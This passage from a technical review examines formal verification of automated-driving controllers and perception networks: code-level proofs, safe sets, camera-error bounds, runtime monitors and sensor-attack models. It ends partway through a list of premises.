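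The two guarantees with no time limit rest on short sets of equations, which a single invariant argument can cover. The BMW logic was much closer to a product, with dozens of possible faults and a real specification, and the engineers had to limit the length of each sequence. A longer time horizon therefore indicates a better proof only if the models are equally detailed.

Computing time was seldom the main burden. At BMW, translating the system into a model was fairly straightforward, but formulating the specifications took a significant amount of time, and the team had to revise them whenever the requirements changed. The work by Tian and colleagues shows that a fully automatic check can pass and still prove little if the formula is weak. Engineers can guard against this by deliberately breaking the design and confirming that the check then fails, as the BMW team did with its specifications.

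Of these results, only Xu and colleagues' proves that a steered car stays in its lane. The proof covers the steering calculation but not the code that would implement it, and it assumes that the controller receives the car's true position. If the camera misplaced the lane centre by 0.3 m, the controller could keep the measured offset within 0.9 m while the car was actually 1.2 m from the centre, with its wheels over the marking.

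## A proof about controller code, worked through

A steering calculation can be proved safe and still go wrong when a programmer turns it into software. In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) therefore check the software itself. Their method, CoCoSaFe, looks for any command from a lane-keeping or cruise controller's C++ code that would move a modelled car out of a set of safe states. They checked three steering controllers, and one passed. The work came from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and the University of York, and Nenchev was at BMW at the time.

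### One step of the motion model

The steering model resembles the simple one from the opening section. Here y is the offset from the lane centre, θ the car's direction, θ_r the road's direction, v the speed and κ the curvature that the controller requests:

dy/dt = v(θ − θ_r)

dθ/dt = vκ

The controller makes a new request every T = 0.2 seconds and holds it in between. During that interval the car's direction changes steadily, so after a time t it is θ + vκt. Putting this into the first equation and adding up the sideways movement over the interval gives the update:

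θ_new = θ + vTκ

y_new = y + vT(θ − θ_r) + ½v²T²κ

Suppose a car on a straight road is travelling at 30 m/s, 0.3 m to the left of the centre and pointing 0.02 radians to the left. The controller requests a curvature of 0.003 per metre to the right, so κ is −0.003. The car covers 6 m in the interval. Its new direction is 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.002 radians, and its new offset is 0.3 + 0.12 − 0.054 = 0.366 m. The car is still drifting away from the centre, but only slightly.

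The last term of the published update is ½vT²κ, but it should have v² instead of v. The published term has units of seconds, and an offset is in metres. In the example, the published term would be about 2 mm instead of 54 mm.

### The contract between steering and speed

A car's speed determines how far it moves sideways in each interval, and the curvature of its path limits how fast it can safely go. Like Xu and colleagues in the previous section, the team used a contract to separate the two functions.

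| Function | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Speed stays between 1 and 130 km/h | Offset stays within 2 m and curvature within 0.15 per metre |
| Cruise control | Curvature stays within 0.15 per metre | A gap of at least 5 m and 0.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead, and a speed the tyres can hold in the bend |

The last guarantee comes from the friction between tyres and road. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.8 and gravity g, it is

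v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

In a bend with a curvature of 0.006 per metre, this allows 130 km/h. At 0.15 per metre it allows 26 km/h.

The team then computed a safe set for each function. A state belongs to the set if some permitted command will keep the car inside it, whatever the road or the vehicle ahead does within the assumed limits. For steering, they divided the speed range into bands and computed 13 sets, each described by 8 to 74 inequalities. Each set took about 30 seconds to compute. For cruise control, they computed 10 sets, one for each band of curvature.

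### A safe set found by hand

At 30 m/s, the corrected update makes the steering set simple enough to work out on paper. Full steering moves the car 2.7 m sideways in one interval (½ × 6² × 0.15). The model lets the road's direction vary by up to 0.1 radians either way, which can add 0.6 m in the wrong direction. To be within 2 m at the next check, a car heading outwards therefore needs

y + 6θ + 0.6 − 2.7 ≤ 2, or y + 6θ ≤ 4.1

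The same holds on the other side. The safe set is exactly the states that meet these conditions and have an offset of at most 2 m, because from each such state some permitted steering leads to another state in the set.

A car 1.5 m from the centre and pointing 0.4 radians (23 degrees) outwards is in the set, since 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9. In the worst case, the road turns 0.1 radians the other way. If the controller requests a curvature of 0.10 back towards the lane, the new offset is 1.5 + 3.0 − 1.8 = 2.7 m, and the controller has failed. If it requests the full 0.15, the new offset is 1.8 m and the car is still in the set.

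Checking one step is enough to prove safety for an unlimited time, by the same kind of induction that Selvaraj and colleagues used. If the code keeps the car in the safe set for one step from every state in the set, then a car that starts in the set stays there at every later step. Nenchev and colleagues do the difficult reasoning when they compute the safe set, which they do once and reuse for every controller. They therefore don't need to follow the car through a long sequence of steps the way the BMW engineers did.

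This argument has a gap, however, because the model calculates the car's position only every 0.2 seconds. In the example with full steering, the car swings out to 2.33 m before returning to 1.8 m, so it breaks the 2 m limit between two checks, both of which it passes. Exact discretisation makes the calculated positions exact only at the checks, so it does not carry the proof over to continuous motion, although the team writes that it does. Selvaraj and colleagues encountered the same problem with their stop line.

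### How the model checker examines the code

The team used CBMC, a bounded model checker for programs in C and related languages. CBMC translates a program into a logical formula that has a solution only if some run of the program breaks a stated rule. A solver then searches for a solution, and any solution it finds contains the inputs that cause the failure.

*CBMC* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) gives a small example of a function that should remove the minus sign from a negative number. It works for every 32-bit integer except −2,147,483,648, because the positive version of that number does not fit into 32 bits. The solver found this input in about four milliseconds. Each randomly chosen input would have about one chance in four billion of exposing the error.

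For a driving controller, the team wrote a short test program with five steps:

1. Let the model checker choose any state and any speed, curvature and road direction within the limits.
2. Assume that the state is in the safe set.
3. Run the controller's code on it.
4. Calculate the next state from the motion model.
5. Assert that the next state is also in the safe set.

The assumption in the second step excludes irrelevant cases, and the assertion in the fifth is the rule to check. CBMC analyzes all the permitted values together rather than one by one. It also models the computer's arithmetic, including rounding, and checks for ordinary programming errors such as reading past the end of an array.

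CBMC unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its contents, and the bound sets that number. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to a similar tool, explains that a bounded model checker can report "true" only if it has unrolled every loop completely. If it has found no error but some loops could continue, it reports "unknown". Nenchev and colleagues used only loops with a fixed maximum number of iterations and set the bound high enough to cover them. A pass therefore applies to the controller's whole calculation, provided they set the bound correctly, which CBMC has an option to check.

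CBMC can also report success without proving anything about the code. Kroening and colleagues warn that this happens when no state satisfies the assumptions, because the assertion then never applies. They also note that CBMC replaces many library functions with approximations that allow more behaviour than the real ones. This makes it less likely to miss errors but may produce false alarms, so engineers should replay a counterexample on the real code.

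### One steering controller passed and two failed

| Steering controller | Lines of code | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-integral | 8 | Refuted | 2.5 minutes |
| Geometric | 12 | Refuted | 4.9 minutes |
| Model-predictive | 1,521 | Verified | 7.8 minutes |

The proportional-integral controller steers in proportion to the car's direction, its offset and the sum of its past offsets. Because that sum is stored between steps, the team had to include it in the state and compute larger safe sets, which took about a minute each.

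The geometric controller uses a formula known from the Stanley robot car:

κ = −(1/L) tan[θ − θ_r + arctan(ky/v)]

L is the distance between the axles, 2.8 m, and k sets how strongly the car responds to its offset. The arctangent term shrinks as the speed rises, so a fast car turns back towards the centre more gently.

In every counterexample, including the hand-worked failure above, the controller requested too little curvature while the car was travelling fairly fast and pointing well away from the road's direction. Nenchev and colleagues explain that the two short controllers do not account for the limits of the safe region. The geometric controller passed when the researchers raised k from 2 to 4. An engineer can therefore use a counterexample to adjust a design and check it again within minutes.

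A refuted controller is not necessarily dangerous in normal driving. The model checker may start the car anywhere in the safe set, including in positions the controller would never steer it into. A controller that fails to recover when the car is pointing 23 degrees away from the road at 108 km/h might still hold the lane from an ordinary start. To find out, engineers could look for a smaller set that this controller never leaves.

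The predictive controller repeatedly plans three steps ahead and picks the best steering within the limits. Its designers solved this planning problem in advance and exported the solution as code containing 144 simpler control rules, each for a different part of the operating range. The controller's success in the check is unsurprising, because its design already included the motion model and limits that the check uses. The check is still useful because it shows that the exported code behaves as designed.

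The team also checked four cruise controllers, and again only the predictive one passed. The most difficult was a small neural network with 30 neurons in its hidden layer. CBMC could not finish checking it within an hour, so the team divided the work:

1. CBMC ran the real network and its surrounding code for two chosen states.
2. CBMC checked the surrounding code for all states, with a three-neuron network in place of the real one.
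3. Marabou, a tool made for neural networks, checked the real network over the whole safe set.

Marabou needed only one minute, and all the checks together took 21.4 minutes. They found a counterexample to the network's safety, in which it braked almost as hard as it could but the gap was already too short. One of the two states chosen for the first step had both cars standing still with no gap between them, which is outside the permitted range. That step can therefore show that the code runs, but it provides little evidence about safety. The network's input was three numbers, the two speeds and the gap, so it was far simpler than a network that processes camera images.

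### Whether the wrong equation reached the software

The missing factor of speed may be only a misprint. One of the team's proofs rescales the offset by the speed, and its algebra works only with the corrected term. The paper contains similar slips, such as a line that limits the gap to the vehicle ahead where it should limit the speed.

The results suggest that the computation used the equation as published. Nenchev and colleagues report that the steering sets become much smaller as speed rises, but with the corrected equation they should hardly change. By the formula in the previous section, a car with outward heading h drifts a further h²/(2k) at any speed, and the team allowed the same curvature k at every speed. A car in the centre of the lane can recover from a heading of about 0.67 radians at walking pace. At 130 km/h, the corrected equation gives a limit of about 0.72 radians, while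 the published one gives 0.19 radians at most, which fits the reported shrinkage.

The team divides the speed range into bands and checks each band against the set of safe states for its highest speed, assuming that a state which is safe at a high speed is also safe at a lower one. With the corrected update, that is not always true. Suppose a car is 2 m from the centre and pointing 0.4 radians outwards, and the road turns away by 0.1 radians. With full steering at 130 km/h, the car is 1.7 m from the centre at the next check. At 108 km/h it is still 2.3 m away and fails. The faster car travels further between checks, so it has swung out and come back before the next one.

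Another hint is that the reported counterexamples show too little steering, but the geometric controller steers too much under the corrected update. At 30 m/s, it turns a heading error of 0.1 radians into −0.11 after one step and about 0.14 after two.

This does not prove that the software contained the wrong equation, and outsiders cannot easily check because the team had no permission to share its data. If the software did contain it, the predictive controller passed a test based on the wrong motion, and the team would need to repeat the calculation before anyone relied on the result.

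### A safe car that has left its lane

The specification has a larger problem than the equation. The proof allows the car to be up to 2 m from the lane centre, but the example car, 1.9 m wide in a 3.6 m lane, has only 0.85 m to spare on each side. At the 2 m limit, the car extends 1.15 m over the line, with about 60 percent of its width in the next lane. If another car of the same width is driving in the middle of that lane, the two overlap by 0.3 m.

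Nenchev and colleagues say that typical road and car widths determine the limit, but 2 m would be about right only for keeping the centre of a car within a lane 4 m wide. Regulators define the task more strictly. The Australian Government's *National Road Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 107/00)* (2022) describes corrective steering as a way to correct lane departure, for example "to avoid crossing lane markings". A controller could pass the check and still let the car cross the markings.

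The limit on the car's direction is even looser, allowing 90 degrees either way, so a car pointing straight across the road would satisfy it. The motion model is no longer accurate at such angles.

The team could easily change 2 m to 0.85 m by computing new safe sets and running the checks again, but the result might be different because of the limit on steering.

### Steering that no tyre could deliver

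A curvature of 0.15 per metre is a turn with a radius of 6.7 m, as in a parking manoeuvre. For comparison, the Australian Government (2018) requires passenger cars to be able to turn within a radius of 12 m. At 130 km/h, a 6.7 m turn would need a sideways acceleration of 196 m/s², about 20 times gravity. With the friction the team assumed, the tyres can achieve a curvature of only 0.006 per metre at that speed. The steering proof therefore assumes 25 times as much curvature as the tyres can achieve, and the torque limits of real systems reduce the achievable curvature further.

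The contract requires cruise control to keep the speed low enough for the curvature, but this friction rule applies only to the cruise controller's check. In the steering check, the speed and the curvature can each take any value in their range, so the check allows a request for 0.15 at 130 km/h as a way to save the car.

Cruise control could not make that request safe afterwards. It would need more than seven seconds to slow the car from 130 to 26 km/h at the model's maximum braking of 4 m/s², while the steering controller can change its request every 0.2 seconds. As the team describes it, the cruise check also uses the same curvature for the current state and the next, so the contract does not cover a sudden change from a gentle bend to a sharp one. The team does note that the friction rule is restrictive unless the controller receives the road's curvature in advance, and it suggests adding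 such a preview.

A better contract would limit the steering request to what the tyres can deliver at each speed, but this would make the proof much harder. Suppose a car is centred and pointing straight ahead at 130 km/h when the road's direction changes by the permitted 0.1 radians. The table shows how far the car drifts before it is parallel to the road again, calculated as h²/(2k).

| Greatest curvature | Where the limit comes from | Drift |
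|---|---|---|
| 0.15 per metre | The proof | 0.03 m |
| 0.006 per metre | Tyre friction | 0.83 m |
| 0.0023 per metre | UN limit of 3 m/s² | 2.2 m |

Under the UN limit, the car cannot stay within even 2 m. Starting at another angle does not help, because the road may turn the other way, so no safe set exists at that speed. If it used all of its tyres' grip, the car would barely stay within 0.85 m. But if the road then swung back to 0.1 radians on the other side, the car would be pointing 0.2 radians away from the road's direction and would drift 3.3 m.

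The model of the road is too harsh in this respect, because real motorways do not change direction so abruptly. It is also too mild, because if the angles are measured from a fixed direction, as the equations imply, the road may never turn more than 0.1 radians from it. A bend of 1,000 m radius turns that far in 100 m. For a convincing proof, engineers would need realistic limits on the steering and a road that bends gradually but can keep bending, as in the model that Xu and colleagues used.

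### Perfect sensors and obedient actuators

Nenchev and colleagues assume perfect perception, so the controller always receives complete and accurate information. They also assume that the lower-level controllers, which move the wheels to produce a requested curvature, are stable, and that the model includes any of these controllers' behaviour that matters for safety. The steering model has no delay, so in the proof the car follows each new request at once.

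*One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) tested cruise control without these two assumptions. It added a small bounded error and a delay between request and response, and checked the same software on three modelled vehicles.

| Delay | Predictive controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Verified | Verified |
| 0.2 s | Verified | Refuted |
| 0.4 s | Refuted | Refuted |

The vehicles also differed in other ways, such as sensor range, but Nenchev considers the delay more important than the range. A proof for one car may therefore not hold for another with the same software but slower actuators. The more realistic model was also harder to work with. Describing its safe sets took between 3,642 and 9,460 inequalities, compared with at most 546 in the earlier cruise-control study, and large errors can leave no safe set. Nobody has yet reported the same test for the steering controllers.

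The size of the programs is another limit. The seven controllers in the study had between 8 and 5,521 lines, although a page by the University of the Bundeswehr Munich describes CoCoSaFe as working on "industrial-scale codebases". The team took the controllers from published research and used them to drive other vehicles in a simulator. The check did not cover deciding when to switch on, responding to the driver or handling faults, which a production system also has to do.

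The team acknowledges many of the limits. The evidence holds only within the model's safe set, and the team recommends combining the method with tests on real driving data. They note that rounding errors can mislead tools for checking neural networks, and that a more complex motion model could make the safe sets impossible to compute. They also call for case studies in cities and bad weather. They do not discuss the 2 m limit or the curvature available at high speed.

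König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, describe how Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, checked the program that decides when an automated car should brake or change lanes. Their tools extracted a model from the C++ code and placed it in simulated motorway traffic with several other cars. The checks covered much more complex situations than a single car in a lane and found two safety-relevant problems during development. But the model checker examined the extracted model, not the code itself, and König and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and actuators.

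Nenchev argues in *developing safe automated driving* that verifying individual components is worthwhile even when nobody can verify the whole chain. The steering study supports this in one respect, because its check takes less than ten minutes and can therefore run after every change to the code. If a carmaker updates only the cruise control, its engineers need to re-verify only the cruise control and its contract with the steering. They could also install the safe set in the car as a monitor that intervenes when a command would take the car outside the set. With the published limits, though, this monitor would not intervene until well over half the car was in the next lane.

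## Proofs that include the camera network or an attacker

Most of the proofs in the last two sections assume perfect sensing, so they do not cover a misread lane marking or a false sensor value. Researchers have included the camera in proofs in several ways, and some have let an attacker choose the sensor values. Each method replaces the assumption of perfect sensing with a weaker one.

### Why lane detection has no specification

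Engineers can write down what "correct" means for a steering rule, for example that the offset never exceeds 0.85 m. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a camera network, which would have to give the lane's position, if there is a lane, for any grid of pixel values. A lane line can be white, yellow, dashed, wet or half covered by snow, and a tar seam can have the same shape and brightness as a worn line. Engineers therefore train networks on labelled pictures, but the labels give the right answer only for those pictures.

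Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) point out in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that engineers need specifications for more than proofs. Unit tests, modular design and contracts like the one between lane keeping and cruise control also depend on a statement of what each part does.

### What a network verifier can prove

Many trained networks consist of layers of units that multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add the results and replace negative totals with zero. A verifier takes a range of inputs, follows it through the layers and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed.

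Suppose a brightness x lies between 0.6 and 0.8. One unit outputs x, another outputs x − 0.5, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The second output lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the simplest method bounds the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. The true difference is always 0.5, so the bound is sound but loose, because the method treats the two outputs as if they could vary independently. Splitting the range of x into halves narrows the bound to between 0.4 and 0.6. Better verifiers, such as CROWN, track how units depend on the same input, but they also lose precision where a unit might or might not output zero.

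Researchers usually check that the network's output is stable. They start from one image, let every pixel change slightly, and prove that the output changes by no more than a set amount. This rules out attacks that add faint noise to that image. The proof does not show that the original output was right, since a network that always places the lane a metre too far left can still be stable.

Wear and weather change pixels by much more. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a marking might be 0.8 and the asphalt around it 0.4. To cover a marking that has worn away, the verifier must let pixels change by 0.4. But if every pixel may change that much, the allowed images include one in which the line has vanished and a new one has appeared a metre to the side. A good detector should give a different answer for that image, and would therefore fail the test.

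### Fog, night and low sun on a single scale

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoided this problem by letting all the pixels change together. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

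The verifier has to cover only one unknown number, s, at each point on the road.

The networks turned camera images directly into steering commands. They were small, with 5,152 to 101,888 units, because larger networks are harder to verify. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban main road, the team trained one network on clear images only and another on all four conditions. The simulated car travelled at 32 km/h with 0.67 m to spare on each side. Under the simple motion model, a steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up that margin in 1.85 seconds, and the team took this error as the tolerance. The verifier calculated how far, on average over the route, each condition could shift the steering from the same network's output in clear conditions.

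The proofs matched the test laps in all six highway comparisons. The main-road results were less consistent, and some are given below as multiples of the tolerance.

| Network and condition | Average shift at full strength | Worst at any one strength | Worst if strength varies along the road | Test laps at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | Not needed | Left the lane |
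| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | Not needed | Left the lane |
| Trained on all four, fog | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | 1.18 | Stayed in lane |
| Trained on all four, night | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | 1.21 | Stayed in lane |

Ghalan and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that testing only at full strength would have missed the danger, which was greatest at an intermediate strength. But the cars left the lane at full strength, where the average shift was well within tolerance. The larger shift cannot explain those failures, because no test lap used the intermediate strength, so the verdict was right but the reason for it may have been wrong. The team plans to run laps at intermediate strengths in future work.

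Averaging over the whole route probably hides some errors. The verifier examined one image for every 1.6 seconds of driving, or 133 images on the main road. An error that lasted from one image to the next could use up most of the room beside the car and still contribute less than one percent of the average. The team first tried judging each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well. They proved a limit on the average, but the link between that average and lane departures is an observation from simulated laps. In one case that passed the proof, the car drifted 0.67 m from the centre, using all the room it had.

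The guarantee also covers only blends of two rendered images, and an equal blend may not look like half as much fog. The team tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the rendered fog. Paired photographs of real roads did not work either, because the two photographs in each pair came from separate drives and had different viewpoints. Rain did not fit the method because the simulator varies it randomly over time. The team leaves glare and snow to later work. Worn markings would be harder still, since paint wears differently on every road.

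### Proving safety up to a limit on the camera's error

Engineers can leave the network out of the proof and assume only that its error stays within a limit. The safe set worked out by hand earlier shows the cost. Its condition, with exact sensing, was y + h²/(2k) ≤ 0.85 for offset y, outward heading error h and greatest steering curvature k. If the measured offset can be wrong by 0.1 m and the measured heading by 0.01 radians, the controller must allow for the worst case:

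(y + 0.1) + (h + 0.01)²/(2k) ≤ 0.85

For a measured heading of 0.02 radians, the greatest safe offset falls from 0.82 m to 0.68 m at 80 km/h, and from 0.76 m to 0.55 m at 130 km/h. For a measured heading of 0.05 radians at 130 km/h, even a car that appears to be exactly in the centre may be unable to stay in its lane.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) applied the same idea to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a wing camera, and a short formula converts them into steering. They assumed an opponent who could set the network's error to the worst value within fixed limits at every moment. Working backwards from the runway edge over a grid of about a million states, they calculated the states from which the opponent could force the aircraft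 off the runway within 20 seconds.

An aircraft that started on the centreline was safe when the error limits were wide enough to include 99.68 percent of the errors in a set of simulated test images. At 99.7 percent the same controller was unsafe, although some controllers with different settings still passed. If a camera takes 20 images a second, the remaining 0.32 percent is about one image every 16 seconds. A single bad image would hardly move the aircraft, but bad images tend to occur in a row because the same shadow stays in view. A runway or a kind of weather missing from the test images could also produce larger errors.

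A worst-case calculation is a stricter test than random sampling. In a second study, on a rover steering round obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. The simulations failed to identify many states that the worst-case calculation showed to be unsafe.

A perception contract makes the limit depend on where the car is. For each true state, it lists the outputs the camera software may give. Engineers can prove that the controller keeps the car safe for every output on the list, but they can only test whether the software's real outputs are always on it.

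Miao and colleagues used such a contract in reverse while a simulated car was driving. A second network estimated which true states could have produced the camera software's output, and the controller steered as if the riskiest of them were the real one. The team ran 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, and counted a run as safe if the car finished it without leaving its lane or hitting the car ahead. All 54 runs were safe with perfect sensing, but only nine were safe with the camera networks, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8 percent on average.

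A theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always among the estimated ones. On test data this held only 91.2 percent of the time, so the 33 successes are test results, not proofs. In the 12 remaining failures, the team found that the true state had been missing at some point. The theorem also requires any steering that keeps the car safe in the riskiest estimated state to keep it safe in the less risky ones too. That is doubtful when the car could be near either marking, because steering hard away from one may take it over the other. The definition of safety was also loose, since the car counted as out of its lane only when its centre crossed the marking.

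### Estimating how often the camera is wrong

Engineers can calculate a probability of failure from the network's measured errors. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. For each true position, they measured how often TaxiNet reported each possible position, then used these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the aircraft's motion. The method works for a network of any size because it doesn't examine the network's internals.

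TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps each, assuming at least a 90 percent chance that it starts centred and straight.

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
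| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Random mix, in the proportions of the image set | 30.7% |

An analyst who pooled all the images would have overestimated the risk in good light tenfold and badly underestimated it in the dark. The same could happen with a lane detector if test images from dry days and wet nights are pooled.

When the order of conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues use a general bound. If the probability of failure in each stretch is at most ε, and the aircraft always ends a stretch in a condition that the next stretch allows for, the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 3 percent, the bound is 26 percent after ten stretches and 95 percent after a hundred, so it is of little use for long journeys.

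These probabilities hold only if future images resemble the counted ones. The model also draws the error at each step independently. If one patch of glare causes the network to make errors for many steps in a row, the real risk may be higher.

### A learned stand-in for the camera

Verifying the network and the motion together requires a model of the images the camera will produce as the vehicle moves. Researchers train a second network to generate these images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents an image generator whose inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. Earlier generators used random inputs with no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of inputs did not correspond to any clear range of conditions.

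On taxiway images, the new generator matched unseen frames more closely than an older one twelve times its size. The team measured only image quality for taxiing, although others had already verified that task with older generators. The team ran its own proofs on emergency braking, using 32-by-32-pixel images and dividing the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Image generator | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | Computing time |
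|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| New, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

Most of the failures provide little evidence about the camera because, in about 31 percent of the range, the vehicle starts too close to the obstacle for any controller to stop it at the benchmark's maximum braking of 7.9 m/s².

The more accurate camera network was much harder to verify. In about ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 m on average, but only 10 cells with a larger network whose estimates were off by 0.17 m. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

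The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal result connects these images to a real camera, and they used only simulated frames. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists another approach that researchers have used, an explicit model of how the camera forms its image. Such a model probably suits a clean runway better than a patched road in the rain.

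### Monitors that stop the system or hand over

A runtime monitor checks the system while it is driving. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft. The camera network sorted each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. A method called conformal prediction then replaced this single combination with a set of possible ones. The researchers used separate calibration images to make the sets just large enough to include the true combination at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. A "shield" allowed only actions that were acceptably safe for every combination in the set.

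If the set includes both the far left and the far right of the taxiway, there may be no such action. Scarbro and colleagues then call the vehicle "stuck" and suggest that it could stop or alert a human operator. Raising the rate from 95 to 99 or 99.5 percent reduced failures but enlarged the sets. The vehicle was then stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than without the method.

The 95 percent figure is an average over images like those used for calibration, so the rate could be 99 percent in daylight and 70 percent at night. The shield also changes where the vehicle goes, and therefore which images its camera records, so the calibration images may no longer be typical. The team left a full safety guarantee to future work.

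On a motorway, a stuck lane-centring system would hand steering back to the driver just when the lane was hard to see, and in a bend the driver might have too little time to take over. The monitor would have to act well before the lane disappeared and detect the problem more reliably than the production cars in the OpenLKA study did. Otherwise, the car would have to slow down safely by itself.

Other monitors check the network's commands instead of its confidence. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives such checks for straight-line highway driving and proves them safe for an unlimited time. It also identifies all the unsafe behaviour of two trained networks. However, a check on whether the car may accelerate can fail if the distances and speeds it receives are wrong.

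### Letting an attacker choose the sensor values

The opponent in Lin and colleagues' calculation is already a kind of attacker, but a limited one. A dirty-road patch could cause errors far outside the range found in ordinary images, so limits based on those images might not include them.

Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, removed the limits on the values an attacker can give the controller. Their models represent each quantity twice, as the physical value and as the value the controller receives. The program normally sets the received value equal to the physical one, but under attack it can set the received value to any number, and the proof must hold for every choice.

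In one of their examples, a car approaching an obstacle may accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards. At 20 m/s and with braking of 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so at 41 m it must brake at once. If an attacker makes the speed sensor report zero, the rule permits acceleration and the car crashes. The researchers then gave the car three speed sensors and a vote on their readings. If an attacker controls only one sensor, the other two outvote it, and the car behaves exactly as it would without the attack.

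Xiang and colleagues define two properties. The first, robust safety, means that the attack cannot make a safe system unsafe. It does not establish that the system was safe without the attack, so engineers must prove that separately. The second is that the attack cannot influence chosen critical quantities. For example, a false cabin temperature must not affect the car's speed. To prove either property, the researchers can combine attacked and unattacked copies of the system in one program, then show that the two agree on the critical quantities after every control cycle. Their case studies are an anti-lock braking system, the MCAS flight-control function of the Boeing 737 MAX, and an autonomous vehicle with a shared communication bus.

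A lane-centring system with one camera and no other source of lane position could not have robust safety in this sense, because the attacker could report an offset of zero while the car drifted out of its lane. A vote among three cameras would help if somebody tampered with one of them, but not if all three filmed the same false line. A more independent source, such as a detailed map with satellite positioning, would make a stronger third vote than a third camera.

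The model does not specify how an attacker changes a value, so one proof can cover many attack methods. The table applies the model to the attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Does a proof with free sensor values cover it? |
|---|---|
| Patch or projected line on the road | Yes, as a false lane position |
| False, frozen or replayed sensor message | Yes |
| Backdoor in the lane-detection network | Yes, as a false lane position |
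| Several sensors misled at once | Only if the proof lets the attacker control all of them |
| Forged steering request | No, because the attacker changes a command and not a measurement |
| Blocked messages that make the controller run late | No, because the model assumes that control cycles keep their normal timing |
| Altered controller software | No |

### Analysing safety and security together

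Engineers must also consider how protections against faults and attacks affect each other. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, reviewed 14 modelling methods that cover both. They use the example of a door that is secure against burglars when locked, but dangerous in a fire. They distinguish four relationships, which also occur in lane keeping:

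- Conditional dependency: a torque limit protects the driver only if an attacker cannot change it.
- Mutual reinforcement: a check that steering requests are plausible can catch both faults and forgeries.
- Antagonism: disconnecting a compromised control unit stops the attack but may also remove the steering assistance.
- Independence: encrypting the driver's contact list has no effect on lane detection.

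Most of the methods build on fault trees or attack trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of smaller events. The two kinds of tree can give different answers for the same diagram. If either of two independent faults can cause a failure and each has a probability of 10 percent, the fault tree gives a failure probability of 19 percent (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01). An attack tree gives 10 percent, the larger of the two values, because it assumes the attacker will choose the best route. Kolb and colleagues found that the methods mostly merge older techniques without adding new ways to represent conflicts such as the locked door. They conclude that researchers still poorly understand how safety and security interact.

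Event-B, one of the 14 methods, has also been central to a study of lane centring. *A Rigorous Analysis Template Process to Capture the Safety Properties* (Alotaibi, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, combines it with STPA, the hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions. An Event-B model consists of variables, events that change them, and invariants that must remain true after every event. Engineers start with a very simple model and add detail in layers, proving that each new layer is consistent with the one before.

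Alotaibi used openpilot as the case study. The model's early layers describe how the driver and the system share control. Later layers add lane keeping and driver monitoring. Another sets time windows for the driver to respond before and after an alert. The thesis also extends the model to adaptive cruise control.

This combination suits a hazard identified in the 2018 US assessment, that neither the driver nor the system is steering. An engineer could write an invariant requiring one of them to be in control at all times. If an event switched lane centring off while the driver was inattentive, the proof would fail at that event. The proof could not show that a real driver responds within the time window, because the length of the window is an assumption.

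The thesis covers cooperation between driver and system, not attackers. An engineer could add an attack as another event, such as a false report that the driver is watching the road. The proof would then show whether the driver or the system was still steering the car, but only for the false reports the engineer had thought to include.

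## The argument for formal verification, premise by premise

Researchers have proved properties of steering rules, controller code and fail-over logic, always for a model and under stated assumptions. A carmaker that wants to rely on such a proof needs an argument connecting it to cars on the road. That argument has five premises:

1. Testing cannot cover enough cases to show that dangerous failures are rare.
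2. Engineers can specify the dangerous outcomes precisely.
3. The model includes everything that affects those outcomes.
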